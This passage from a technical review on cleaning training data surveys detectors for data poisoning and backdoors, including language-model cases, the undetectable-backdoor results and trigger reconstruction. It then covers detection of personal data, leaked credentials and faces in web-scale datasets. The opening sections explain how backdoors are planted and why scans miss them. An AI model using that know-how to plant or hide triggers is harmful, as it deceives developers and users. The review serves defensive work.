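|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
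| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10% poison | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new detector was the most consistent, scoring at least 83% on all eight attacks. ISPL scored higher on six of them but much lower on the last attack in the table. Filtering with the new detector lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images it removed were harmless.

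The assumption failed in one of the attacks with 5% poison. Each model was trained on half of the dataset, which still contained so many triggered images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead fixed this, but a maintainer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would not know to make the change. Training 100,000 models is also infeasible for a large text dataset.

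### Comparing suspect data with clean data

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) drop a different assumption, that the maintainer has only the suspect data. They suppose the maintainer also has some data known to be clean, and they consider only attacks that change a model.

The test uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one. For each possible label, it measures how odd that label would be for the record, then finds the share of reference records that are at least as odd. The set contains every label whose share is above a threshold *ε*. If the order of the records carries no information, the set includes the correct label with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

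Suppose *ε* is 0.05 and someone has added a trigger to a photograph of a dog. With a model trained on clean data, "dog" gets 0.40 and "airliner" gets 0.01, so the set is {dog}. With a model trained on the suspect data, "dog" gets 0.02 and "airliner" gets 0.60, so the set is {airliner}. The test flags the photograph because the two sets have no label in common. If both datasets were clean and independent of each other, both sets would include the correct label at least 0.95², or about 90%, of the time, so at most 10% of photographs would cause a false alarm.

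The guarantee on missed detections depends heavily on how the paper defines an effective attack. An attack is effective on an input if the suspect model's set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set excludes it. These two sets cannot overlap, so the test catches every input on which the attack is effective by this definition. An attack can work in the ordinary sense without meeting the definition.

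In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the test missed 1.4% of triggered images and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. With only 0.002% poison, the trigger still worked on 69% of images, and the test missed 48%. The test did better than this on Witches' Brew, an attack that makes tiny changes to correctly labelled images so that a model misclassifies one chosen picture. That attack succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%.

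These rates mostly come from images the models had not trained on, so they do not show how many poisoned records a maintainer would find inside a dataset. The theory also covers only data with a fixed list of labels, and only attacks that alter existing records. For a web crawl, the main obstacle is that nobody has a version known to be clean. If a maintainer did have the exact original, comparing hashes would reveal every changed record with less computation. The test is more useful for new batches from a source whose earlier data someone has checked, although Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data it needs.

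### When the possible triggers are known

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) assumes that the defender knows which changes an attacker might use as triggers, such as any small change to an image, and knows that these changes never alter the correct label. The paper therefore rejects the premise that nothing in the data marks a feature as planted, because a trigger can be recognized when it appears with a wrong label.

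They first explain why backdoors are possible. Suppose a spam filter represents each email by two numbers. The first is 1 for spam and −1 for other email, and the second is 0 for all ordinary email. An attacker adds spam marked with a second number of 1 and labelled "not spam". A filter that subtracts twice the second number from the first, and calls positive results spam, matches every label in the training data. It scores ordinary spam at 1, other email at −1 and marked spam at −1. The backdoor doesn't change the scores of ordinary email because the second number is always 0 there.

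Manoj and Blum call this spare room memorization capacity, and prove that a backdoor attack, as they define it, is possible exactly when there is room for at least one trigger. The number of poisoned records the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later found something similar in language models.

A defender who knows the possible triggers can train the spam filter to classify messages correctly with and without each of them. This training labels ordinary spam with a trigger added as "spam", but the poisoned records label the same input "not spam". No filter can fit both labels, so if there are enough poisoned records, the training error stays high and reveals the attack. In a test on handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poisoned records.

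They also proved that filtering out poison and learning a model that resists backdoors are nearly the same problem. Under their assumptions, a method for either can be turned into a method for the other if poison makes up at most about a sixth of the data. Developers therefore can't avoid the difficulty of filtering by using a training method that tolerates poison, because such a method would also solve the filtering problem.

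This approach would miss the cats in hats, because their labels are correct. It also doesn't cover triggers outside the list of possible changes, and that list is hard to write for text. A topic or a person's name can act as a trigger, and changing either often changes the right answer.

### What a clean scan is worth

The possibility theorems all require knowledge that a maintainer of web data usually lacks, and experiments on text also show that poison is hard to detect. When Draganov and colleagues tested their own attack, even filters given information about it flagged at most about 6% of the records, and the planted preference remained. *AI Integrity* (2026), a review of defences against backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, lists this attack among several for which its authors know of no detection technique.

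A scan that finds nothing is evidence only against the kinds of poison it can detect. Suppose a maintainer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has poisoned a dataset, and that any poison is equally likely to be of a known or an unknown kind. The scan catches the known kind 98% of the time, never catches the unknown kind and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of poison falls to 2.6%. A scan that never missed the known kind would give almost the same result, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unknown kind.

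Scanning is still worthwhile because it makes known attacks harder. *AI Integrity* estimates that if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens. That is 1,000 times as many as without the filter, though still only 0.00029% of the data. The review also suggests searching for data that would teach particular catastrophic behaviours, since there may be far fewer such behaviours than possible triggers.

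Provenance adds information that isn't in the records. Only provenance could separate the two sets of cat photographs, because the files don't show who took the pictures or why. A maintainer can also use it to decide which records to check most closely. If trusted contributors supplied 90% of a dataset, the maintainer can concentrate on the other 10%. But a trusted contributor can pass on poison unknowingly.

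Tests on a trained model look for the effect of poison, so they can catch records that appear harmless. In the German experiment, anyone who mentioned Michael in a prompt would have seen the model switch languages. But the trigger is hard to guess. Some tests avoid this problem by comparing a suspect model with reference models trained on known data, but according to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), such a comparison can also flag a model only because its developer trained it too briefly.

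A model trained on a clean dataset can still contain a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if nobody can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how a dishonest developer can plant such a backdoor in some networks by changing only the random numbers in the first layer. The training data stay the same, so no check of the dataset could reveal the backdoor.

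Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor a model's behaviour in use. Such monitoring can also help the maintainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker plants a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned records, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. Repeating the attacker's training gives the defender a model that recognises the trigger.

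In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, a simple secret rule became easier to plant and to reconstruct at the same rate. A rule based on a hard cryptographic problem was impossible to plant or reconstruct. The proof doesn't help anyone notice a backdoor, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set it off. But once users or testers have collected enough examples, a maintainer could reconstruct the rule and use it to search the dataset for the records that caused the backdoor.

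## Finding personal information and credentials in text and code

Personal information is easier to search for than poison because many identifiers have a fixed format. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain name, and the last digit of a card number depends on the other digits. But product codes, equations and software constants can match the same formats, so the more accurate methods also use the surrounding words, which requires more computation.

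### Patterns and checksums

The method that needs the least computation is a regular expression, a formula that describes the shape of a piece of text. One for US phone numbers might match groups of three, three and four digits separated by hyphens. It would find phone numbers, but also part numbers with the same shape. Subramani and colleagues used regular expressions in their 2026 study of identifiers that models repeat, because model-based detectors are slightly more accurate but too slow for pretraining data.

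A checksum can rule out some false matches. The Luhn check, the card checksum described earlier, accepts 4111 1111 1111 1111 because its total is 30, a multiple of 10. But for any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the total a multiple of 10, so about one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes. If a dataset contains a million random 16-digit product codes, about 100,000 of them will pass as card numbers.

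The checksum for IBANs, the international bank account numbers, uses division by 97, so only about one random string in 97 passes. A 2023 audit of the web dataset C4 by Subramani and colleagues shows how much this helps. They ran their own regular expressions and Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a model for recognising names. They then checked 200 random matches of each type by hand:

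| Type | Presidio's matches in C4 | Presidio's precision | Regular expressions' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 9.1 million | 99.0% | 74.5% |
| IBANs | 4,777 | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| Phone numbers | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| Names | 1.44 billion | 52.0% | Not tested |
| IP addresses | 1.9 million | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Card numbers | 61,405 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| US Social Security numbers | 2.4 million | 0% | 0% |

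The regular expression for IBANs had no checksum, so it also matched book numbers and hashes. Presidio often labelled a single colon as an IP address, which should be easy to fix. Despite the zeros for Social Security numbers, C4 may still contain some. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of Presidio's matches, or about 35,000 numbers, could be real.

Counting the matches in each document takes little effort and finds the worst cases. The 100 documents with the most matches had between 999 and 6,888 each. They included 31 lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' names and eight sets of US voter records. But about 98% of the documents with matches had six or fewer, so removing the worst documents would leave most of the affected ones.

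### Context words

A detector can also reject a match because of the words near it. For their 2026 study, Subramani and colleagues added rules that look for terms such as "ISBN" or "part number" near a possible phone number or IP address. Other rules discard placeholders such as 123-456-7890 and check that a phone number's area code is valid. They ran the detector on the whole of the Pile and checked 250 matches of each type by hand to estimate how many were real:

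| Type | Matches | Estimated real identifiers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| The same with +1 in front | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

The estimates leave out any identifiers that the patterns missed, including all phone numbers from other countries. The older patterns published by Elazar and colleagues had almost zero precision for phone numbers. The rules improved on this, but nearly four in five matches were still false. For example, the programming constant 2147483647 looks like a phone number because it has ten digits and begins with 214, a Dallas area code. Phone numbers were harder to identify in the Pile than in C4, possibly because the Pile contains a lot of mathematics and technical writing.

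### Models that label spans

A span-labelling model uses the surrounding text to label each token, so it can distinguish "Rose" the person from "Rose" the flower, which regular expressions cannot do. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model of this kind from OpenAI. It detects eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for tokens that begin a span, continue it, end it or are a complete span by themselves. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33.

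Suppose a sentence mentions Maria Jensen, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Begins a name | Ends a name | Complete name | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Jensen | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Privacy Filter compares whole sequences of labels and rejects impossible ones, such as a name that begins but never ends. Choosing the most likely label for each token in "Maria Jensen" separately would produce that error. Labeling the two words as the beginning and end of a name scores 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27, while labeling "Maria" as a one-word name and "Jensen" as ordinary text scores 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so the filter marks "Maria Jensen" as one name. Users can adjust the scoring to flag more or less text.

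Privacy Filter's categories are fixed unless someone trains it further. GLiNER, a family of span-labelling models, takes the category names as input along with the text, so a maintainer who needs to find patient numbers can include them as a category. But Hsu and Berlin point out that popular versions process the category names again for every record, and more detailed descriptions take longer.

Asking a large language model to list all the personal information in a record is more expensive still. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared this method with four others, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows some of the results as F1, which combines precision and the detection rate. A detector gets credit only if it marks exactly the right characters:

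| Synthetic benchmark | Presidio | GLiNER | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text (AI4Privacy) | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.855 | 0.543 |
| Financial documents (Gretel) | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| Medical questions (SPY) | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.702 |

Developers can also use large language models to label training examples for smaller detectors. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a model trained on both these labels and human ones. On human-labelled text in seven languages, the model's F1 was 0.882, compared with 0.691 for a newer version of GLiNER and 0.614 for Presidio.

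### A small detector with few false alarms

Hsu and Berlin of Cisco used GPT-5 Mini to label 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, then trained a 141-million-parameter detector on them. The detector has two classifiers that share one language model. The first identifies which of 12 categories appear in a record, and the second marks the exact characters that belong to each category. The detector keeps a mark only if the first classifier also found that category in the record, so the second can use a low threshold without producing too many false positives.

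Hsu and Berlin cite PII-TRACE, a 2026 benchmark of chatbot conversations, as evidence that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless text. They therefore used 100,000 real chatbot conversations to set thresholds, choosing for each detector and category the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. Because this limit applies to each category separately, a detector searching for all 12 categories could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

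The table gives some of the detection rates at those thresholds, scored against Hsu and Berlin's own labels. A dash means that a detector has no matching category:

| Benchmark and category | Hsu and Berlin | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, email addresses | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| AI4Privacy, phone numbers | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
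| AI4Privacy, card numbers | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| AI4Privacy, tax numbers | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |
| Nemotron, phone numbers | 99.5% | 98.9% | 91.5% | 86.6% |
| Nemotron, IP addresses | 98.6% | 72.1% | 65.2% | – |

Under Hsu and Berlin's labels, the new detector had the highest detection rate in 11 of 14 comparisons. It still led in nine of them under the benchmarks' original labels, so its advantage does not come only from their choice of labels. But the labels greatly affect the size of its lead. NVIDIA's GLiNER found 99.5% of the IP addresses in Nemotron under the original labels, which leave out IP addresses inside web addresses. NVIDIA had trained GLiNER on other Nemotron records whose labels also leave them out.

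The comparison may also overstate how much personal information the other detectors would leave in a dataset. When they missed an identifier that the new detector found, they had usually assigned it to the wrong category. For example, NVIDIA's GLiNER labelled a German card number as a tax number, but a maintainer who masks both kinds would still have removed the number.

A 0.1% false positive rate gives good precision only for common identifiers. Phone numbers appeared in 0.41% of the conversations, so a detector that finds 90% of them at that false positive rate would have a precision of about 79%. The same rates would give a precision below 1% for an identifier that appears in one record in 100,000.

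Detection rates also varied by language. Hsu and Berlin looked at card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels marked as positive. Their detector found at least 97% of these in English and five other European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's GLiNER found 54% to 88% in the European languages, 41% in Hindi and 51% in Telugu.

The new detector is also much faster. These are the speeds on one graphics processor, and how long each detector would take to screen a fine-tuning dataset of two million records of similar length:

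| Detector | Records per second | Memory (GiB) | Two million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Berlin | 59.7 | 0.33 | 9 hours |
| Fastino GLiNER2 | 30.8 | 5.77 | 18 hours |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 13.4 | 11.03 | 41 hours |
| Privacy Filter | 6.1 | 6.25 | 92 hours |

At these speeds, scanning the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would take the new detector about two years on one processor, or roughly a week on 100. Privacy Filter would take 20 years on one processor. Web documents are often longer than chatbot messages, so the real times would probably be higher.

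### Performance on unfamiliar text

Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal information in PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark, with a precision of 94%. But de Bourcy and colleagues also tested it on short invented sentences, some of which had a clue such as "This is my home landline number" before or after the identifier. The detection rate fell sharply without a clue:

| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
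|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Names | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Addresses | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

The filter may therefore miss a bare phone number in a list or a web page footer, even though a regular expression would find it easily. It does better with addresses that people disguise to hide them from crawlers, for instance by writing "[dot]" for a full stop. In a small test, it found 98% of the disguised email and web addresses, though its precision was only 56%.

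Mathematical text causes the opposite problem, because detectors flag harmless passages as personal information. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, tested detectors on 1,000 online tutoring sessions. Presidio found 74.7% of the personal information, but its precision was only 25.4%. It wrongly flagged 344 passages as driving licence numbers and 3,386 as dates, although the sessions contained only three or four real dates. Dates made up more than three quarters of its false positives, so turning off that category would have raised its precision to about 60% with almost no loss of privacy.

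Language models did much better. Gemini 3 Pro found 76.0% of the personal information with a precision of 88.7%. Zhou and colleagues credit much of the improvement to prompts that explain the problem with mathematics, but these figures come from a basic prompt without that explanation. Telling the model which messages contained mathematics raised its F1 only from 0.818 to 0.821. The benchmark may also favour language models, because one helped decide which passages were personal and invented the names that replaced the real ones.

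Privacy Filter also scored low on SPY, partly because SPY labels only the author's own details. Its precision was 41% and its detection rate was 80%. After de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of SPY's training data, its F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962. Uppala found that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough for a custom detector. An older multilingual model fine-tuned on 500 examples from AI4Privacy had an F1 of 0.888 on that benchmark, compared with 0.855 for Privacy Filter.

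*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which combines ten datasets, reports the lowest scores. The best of the eight detectors it tested, Presidio, had an F1 of 0.139. Mismatched categories only partly explain this. Of the 3,383 labelled items in the test, 873 are financial figures such as a company's revenue, which are not personal information. A detector that missed all of these but made no other errors would still have an F1 of 0.85, or about 0.76 if it also missed companies, other organisations and miscellaneous names.

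Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how the benchmark defines and scores the categories that do match. Its "person" category includes ages, heights and eye colours. A detector must also mark exactly the right words, so one that marks "Maria Jensen" as a single name may get no credit if the benchmark labels the two words separately.

Other results suggest errors in the conversion or scoring. Presidio's F1 for email addresses was 0.13 on PIIBench, although 99% of its email matches in C4 were correct. Jha describes IP addresses and IBANs as outside Presidio's coverage, but the 2023 audit used Presidio to find both. PIIBench is therefore weak evidence of how much personal information these detectors would miss in a real dataset.

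### Missed names and languages

Names are harder to detect than email addresses because they have no fixed format. Across Uppala's benchmarks, Privacy Filter had an average F1 of 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for names. Changing the case of one letter can also affect whether a detector finds a name. In examples Zhou and colleagues invented based on real failures in the tutoring data, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "i am Lam" but not in "I am Lam".

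De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, but neither they nor Uppala reports detection rates by ethnic group. An average detection rate could hide a much lower rate for some groups, whose members would be more likely to remain exposed in the released dataset. A maintainer can check by putting names from different groups into the same sentences and comparing how many from each group the detector finds.

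Evidence is mixed on how well Privacy Filter works across languages. In de Bourcy and colleagues' synthetic tests in 13 languages outside the main benchmark, its detection rate ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese. In Uppala's tests on names in encyclopaedic text, its F1 score was 0.40 in English, 0.07 in Portuguese, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

Uppala attributes the low scores to unfamiliar text and probably to gaps in the training data. But OpenAI designed the filter to find private individuals, and many people named in an encyclopaedia are public figures, so some of the names it missed may be names it was meant to ignore. This doesn't explain why scores vary so much between languages, so a maintainer working in Farsi or Ukrainian should test the filter on local text before relying on it.

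*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such tests, with 13,427 records in 25 languages and nine scripts. The benchmark systematically varies the language, format, difficulty and type of document, so developers can see which conditions cause a detector to fail.

### Passwords and keys

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and keys for online services in code they publish. Some services give all their keys a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix followed by 32 letters and digits. Searching for that format can find these keys with few false matches, but it cannot find a password that someone made up.

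For strings without a known format, scanners can measure randomness, often with Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of a string's characters that are a particular character, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum has one term for each distinct character. The variable name "maximum_number_of_login_attempts" has 32 characters, including five m's and four underscores, and its entropy is 3.86 bits per character. A random 32-character key in which six characters appear twice and 20 appear once has an entropy of 4.63 bits per character, so a threshold of 4.3 would separate the two.

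Entropy checks work poorly on short strings. The word "password" has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character, and no string of eight characters can exceed 3. These checks can also flag strings that are not secret, since file hashes and order numbers can look as random as keys. De Bourcy and colleagues list hashes, placeholders and sample credentials among the harmless strings that Privacy Filter may flag.

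On CredData, a collection of code files with labelled credentials, the filter detected 96.5% of the tokens that belonged to real credentials, with a precision of 75%. It was less accurate at finding where each credential started and ended, with an F1 of 0.62 for exact matches. The code in CredData was chosen because it contains strings that look like credentials, so these rates may not hold for an ordinary code dataset. If real credentials are rarer there, precision could be much lower.

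Live verification can confirm that a key is real by sending it to the service it appears to belong to and checking whether the service accepts it. This removes nearly all false positives, but misses keys for services the scanner does not support and passwords for private systems. It also means using a stranger's credential without permission, so a maintainer should get legal advice first.

Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, used this method on Common Crawl and counted only keys and passwords that still worked. According to Cybersecurity Help's *12,000 API keys and passwords found in DeepSeek's training data*, the scan covered 2.67 billion pages from December 2024. It found 11,908 working credentials, as the technology news site The Stack reported, or about one for every 224,000 pages. Truffle Security also found far more apparent secrets that it could not verify.

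The scan examined Common Crawl, not the data DeepSeek used, although the headline mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Many of the keys were in the HTML or JavaScript of web pages, which text extraction usually removes, so a text dataset built from the same crawl would probably contain fewer of them. A dataset that keeps the page code could contain them all.

About 63% of the keys appeared on more than one page, and one key for the service WalkScore appeared more than 57,000 times across 1,871 subdomains. Once a scanner verifies one copy of a key, a maintainer can find every other exact copy with an ordinary text search.

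## Finding faces and identity documents in images

A text detector can find a passport number in a caption but not in a photograph of the passport, where the number is stored as pixels. A face can identify someone without any text. An image's caption or web address can also name the person shown, as in "Maria Jensen at the school fair" or a link ending in maria-jensen-cv.jpg. Many image files also contain Exif tags, which are metadata added by the camera or its owner that can include a name and the exact place where the picture was taken.

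### The CommonPool audit

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Rachel Hong and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its links come from pages that Common Crawl saved between 2014 and 2022. In April 2025, the team downloaded the smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the total. About a fifth of the images no longer loaded, though their captions were still in the list.

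That left about ten million images, too many to look through, so the team used software to find candidates. They extracted the text from each image, then ran Presidio and a keyword search on that text and the captions. They looked at the flagged images and counted only what they could confirm. This check was essential because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits and letters for identity or account numbers.

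CommonPool linked to images of payment cards with names and security codes, US driving licences and Social Security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates. One Social Security number was in a military document posted by a social media account with the same name as the person in the document. CommonPool linked to a copy on another site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy. Another image showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

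The team gave examples of identity documents but no total. They did count résumés, in four steps:

1. A search of the extracted text for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" found 3,770 images.
2. Of these, 3,634 still loaded.
3. The team removed anything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, which left 805.
4. They looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news story matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. This left 168.

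Of the 168, 112 included a physical address. Some also gave a passport number, a religion, a disability or the birth dates of the person's children. Nearly two thirds came from Bing and Pinterest image servers, so a maintainer who blocked job sites would have missed most of them.

### Reading text and recognising documents

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts pictures of text into characters. A maintainer can then apply the same detectors as for ordinary text, but they can only find what the OCR software has read correctly. Hong's team tested four free programs on 100 random CommonPool images. The best, PaddleOCR, found 68% of the legible words, and the others found 47%, 18% and 8%. Most OCR software is designed for scanned pages or handwriting, while web images include screenshots, product labels and blurry photographs.

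OCR errors affect long identifiers most. A card number usually appears as four groups of four digits. If OCR reads each group correctly 68% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole number correctly only about 21% of the time (0.68⁴). A single wrong digit also makes the number fail its checksum, so a detector that relies on the checksum would discard it.

An image classifier can recognise an identity document by its layout, so it could catch a card whose digits are too blurred for OCR. A maintainer can train a classifier on labelled pictures of passports, cards and licences, or use CLIP to flag images whose embeddings are close to that of the phrase "a photo of a passport".

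However, this kind of classifier cannot easily tell a real document from a specimen, and CommonPool contains pictures of both real and fake identity documents. It therefore works best as a fast first filter, followed by slower, more accurate OCR on the images it flags. Keywords alone are a crude filter, and in the résumé search only 22% of the images that loaded showed a legible document that might belong to a real person.

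### Face detection and blurring

A face detector is a neural network that draws a box around each face it finds and gives the box a confidence score. It does not work out whose face it is. Researchers usually count a face as found if the detector's box overlaps the true one closely enough, which they measure by intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Suppose a face fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the right size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 9,500 pixels and the combined area is 10,500, so the IoU is 0.90. With the same error on a face of 20 by 20 pixels, the overlap is 300 pixels and the combined area is 500, so the IoU falls to 0.60. Small faces are therefore harder to locate by this measure, and they also contain less detail for the network to recognise.

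CommonPool's maintainers ran a face detector called SCRFD on every image and published the coordinates of a box around each face it found. When someone downloads the dataset, the software blurs the area inside each box. *DataComp* (2023), the maintainers' own paper, reports that blurring had a negligible effect on the performance of models trained on the images.

The maintainers also compared SCRFD with Rekognition, a commercial system from Amazon. They counted a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in an image. SCRFD had a detection rate of 90.5% and a precision of 75.9%, compared with 93.8% and 86.1% for Rekognition.

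To find out what SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found at least one face and SCRFD found none. The team checked these by hand and found that 854 showed a real person, 357 a drawing or cartoon, and 234 no face. Most of the missed faces were small, with boxes under 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images had a name in the picture or caption, and 48 showed a child who was clearly under 13.

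### How certain the estimates are

The team scaled up both counts to the whole dataset. They found the 168 résumés in a thousandth of CommonPool, which suggests about 168,000 overall. The 854 images with missed faces are 0.854% of those tested, or about 109 million out of 12.8 billion. The well-known figures of "at least" 142,000 résumés and 102 million images are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals:

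| | Count in sample | Central estimate | 95% interval | Later, wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés matched to a person online | 168 | 168,000 | 142,000 to 194,000 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images in which SCRFD missed every face | 854 | 109 million | 102 to 117 million | 100 to 119 million |

The original intervals use the rule that a count *n* of rare items in a random sample has a 95% interval of roughly *n* ± 1.96√*n*. For the résumés, this gives 168 ± 25. The team later widened both intervals because it had made several estimates from the same data.

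These intervals account only for sampling error, and other errors mostly make the estimates too low. The résumé search missed any document that the OCR software misread and anyone without a public profile. Scaling up all 805 legible résumés would give about 805,000. The face estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed, and images in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. However, it also assumes that every link works, which pushes it up. If a fifth of the links are dead, as in April 2025, a new download would contain about 86 million such images. Both estimates count images rather than people, and some of the résumés appeared on more than one site.

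Press reports gave larger numbers. An extract from MIT Technology Review's article, republished by The Living Library, reports hundreds of millions of images containing personal information, thousands of validated identity documents and over 800 validated job applications. The last figure is probably the 805 legible résumés, of which the team matched only 168 to real people. The paper has no count of validated identity documents. Presidio flagged several thousand possible government identifiers, but that count was made before anyone had checked them. "Hundreds of millions" may well be true if it includes every recognisable face, but it isn't one of the audit's estimates.

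### Whose faces detectors miss

Face detectors, like name detectors, may miss some groups more often than others. *SynPAIN* (2025) tested FaceReader, a program for analysing facial expressions, on computer-generated portraits. FaceReader failed to find 11.4% of Black faces, compared with 2.2% of Middle Eastern, 1.0% of White and 0.8% of East Asian faces. If it missed faces in real photographs at the same rates, blurring only the faces it found would leave Black people exposed more than ten times as often as White people.

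Similar evidence comes from real photographs. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images from a standard face-detection benchmark by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained a detector on them. The detector found Black people's faces notably less often than other people's. The team had removed images with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces, so these cannot explain the gap. About 71% of the labelled data showed White people, and leaving Black people out of the training data widened the disparity more than leaving out any other group. One person assigned all the labels, so some may be wrong.

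CommonPool's maintainers checked for bias by running SCRFD on FairFace, a collection of portraits labelled by ethnicity, sex and age. SCRFD found the central face in every image. But as Moussi and colleagues point out, FairFace consists of tightly cropped pictures of single faces. These are much easier to process than crowd scenes or dark snapshots, so the test could not have revealed the failures that the audit found.

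The evidence on age is mixed. The faces that SCRFD missed in CommonPool were smaller and darker than those it found, and Rekognition estimated their average age at 26, compared with 34 for the others. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a benchmark for measuring such differences. A project summary, *FHIBE*, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and those with lighter skin, though results varied by model and task. Rekognition's age estimates may be unreliable on tiny faces, which could explain the conflicting results on age.

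The choice of detector can matter more than any of this. *FairDeFace* (2025) compared five detectors on several face collections. On one collection with apparently poor image quality, MTCNN found nearly every face, RetinaFace found 28% and SSD found almost none. RetinaFace and SSD found almost every face in the other collections. A maintainer should therefore compare several detectors before choosing one, and report the results by skin tone, age and face size.

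### Matching known illegal images

Maintainers need a different method for child sexual abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries, even for research. Authorised organisations such as the UK's Internet Watch Foundation keep lists of hashes of images that their analysts have confirmed as illegal. A maintainer can compare a dataset with such a list without opening any images. Many of these lists use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can also match resized or compressed copies.

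The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of over five billion image links and captions released by LAION, a German non-profit. In December 2023, researchers found known child abuse images among the links, mainly by matching hashes, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the image addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada. They had examined only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE, 2023), so more probably remained.

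LAION withdrew its datasets and, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, noted that European privacy law also required immediate deletion of this material. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). Using image and link hashes from its partners, LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including 1,008 that the Stanford team had found.

That is about one link in two million. A classifier with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would also have flagged five million harmless images, which somebody would have had to review. Hash matching avoids this because two unrelated images very rarely have the same hash.

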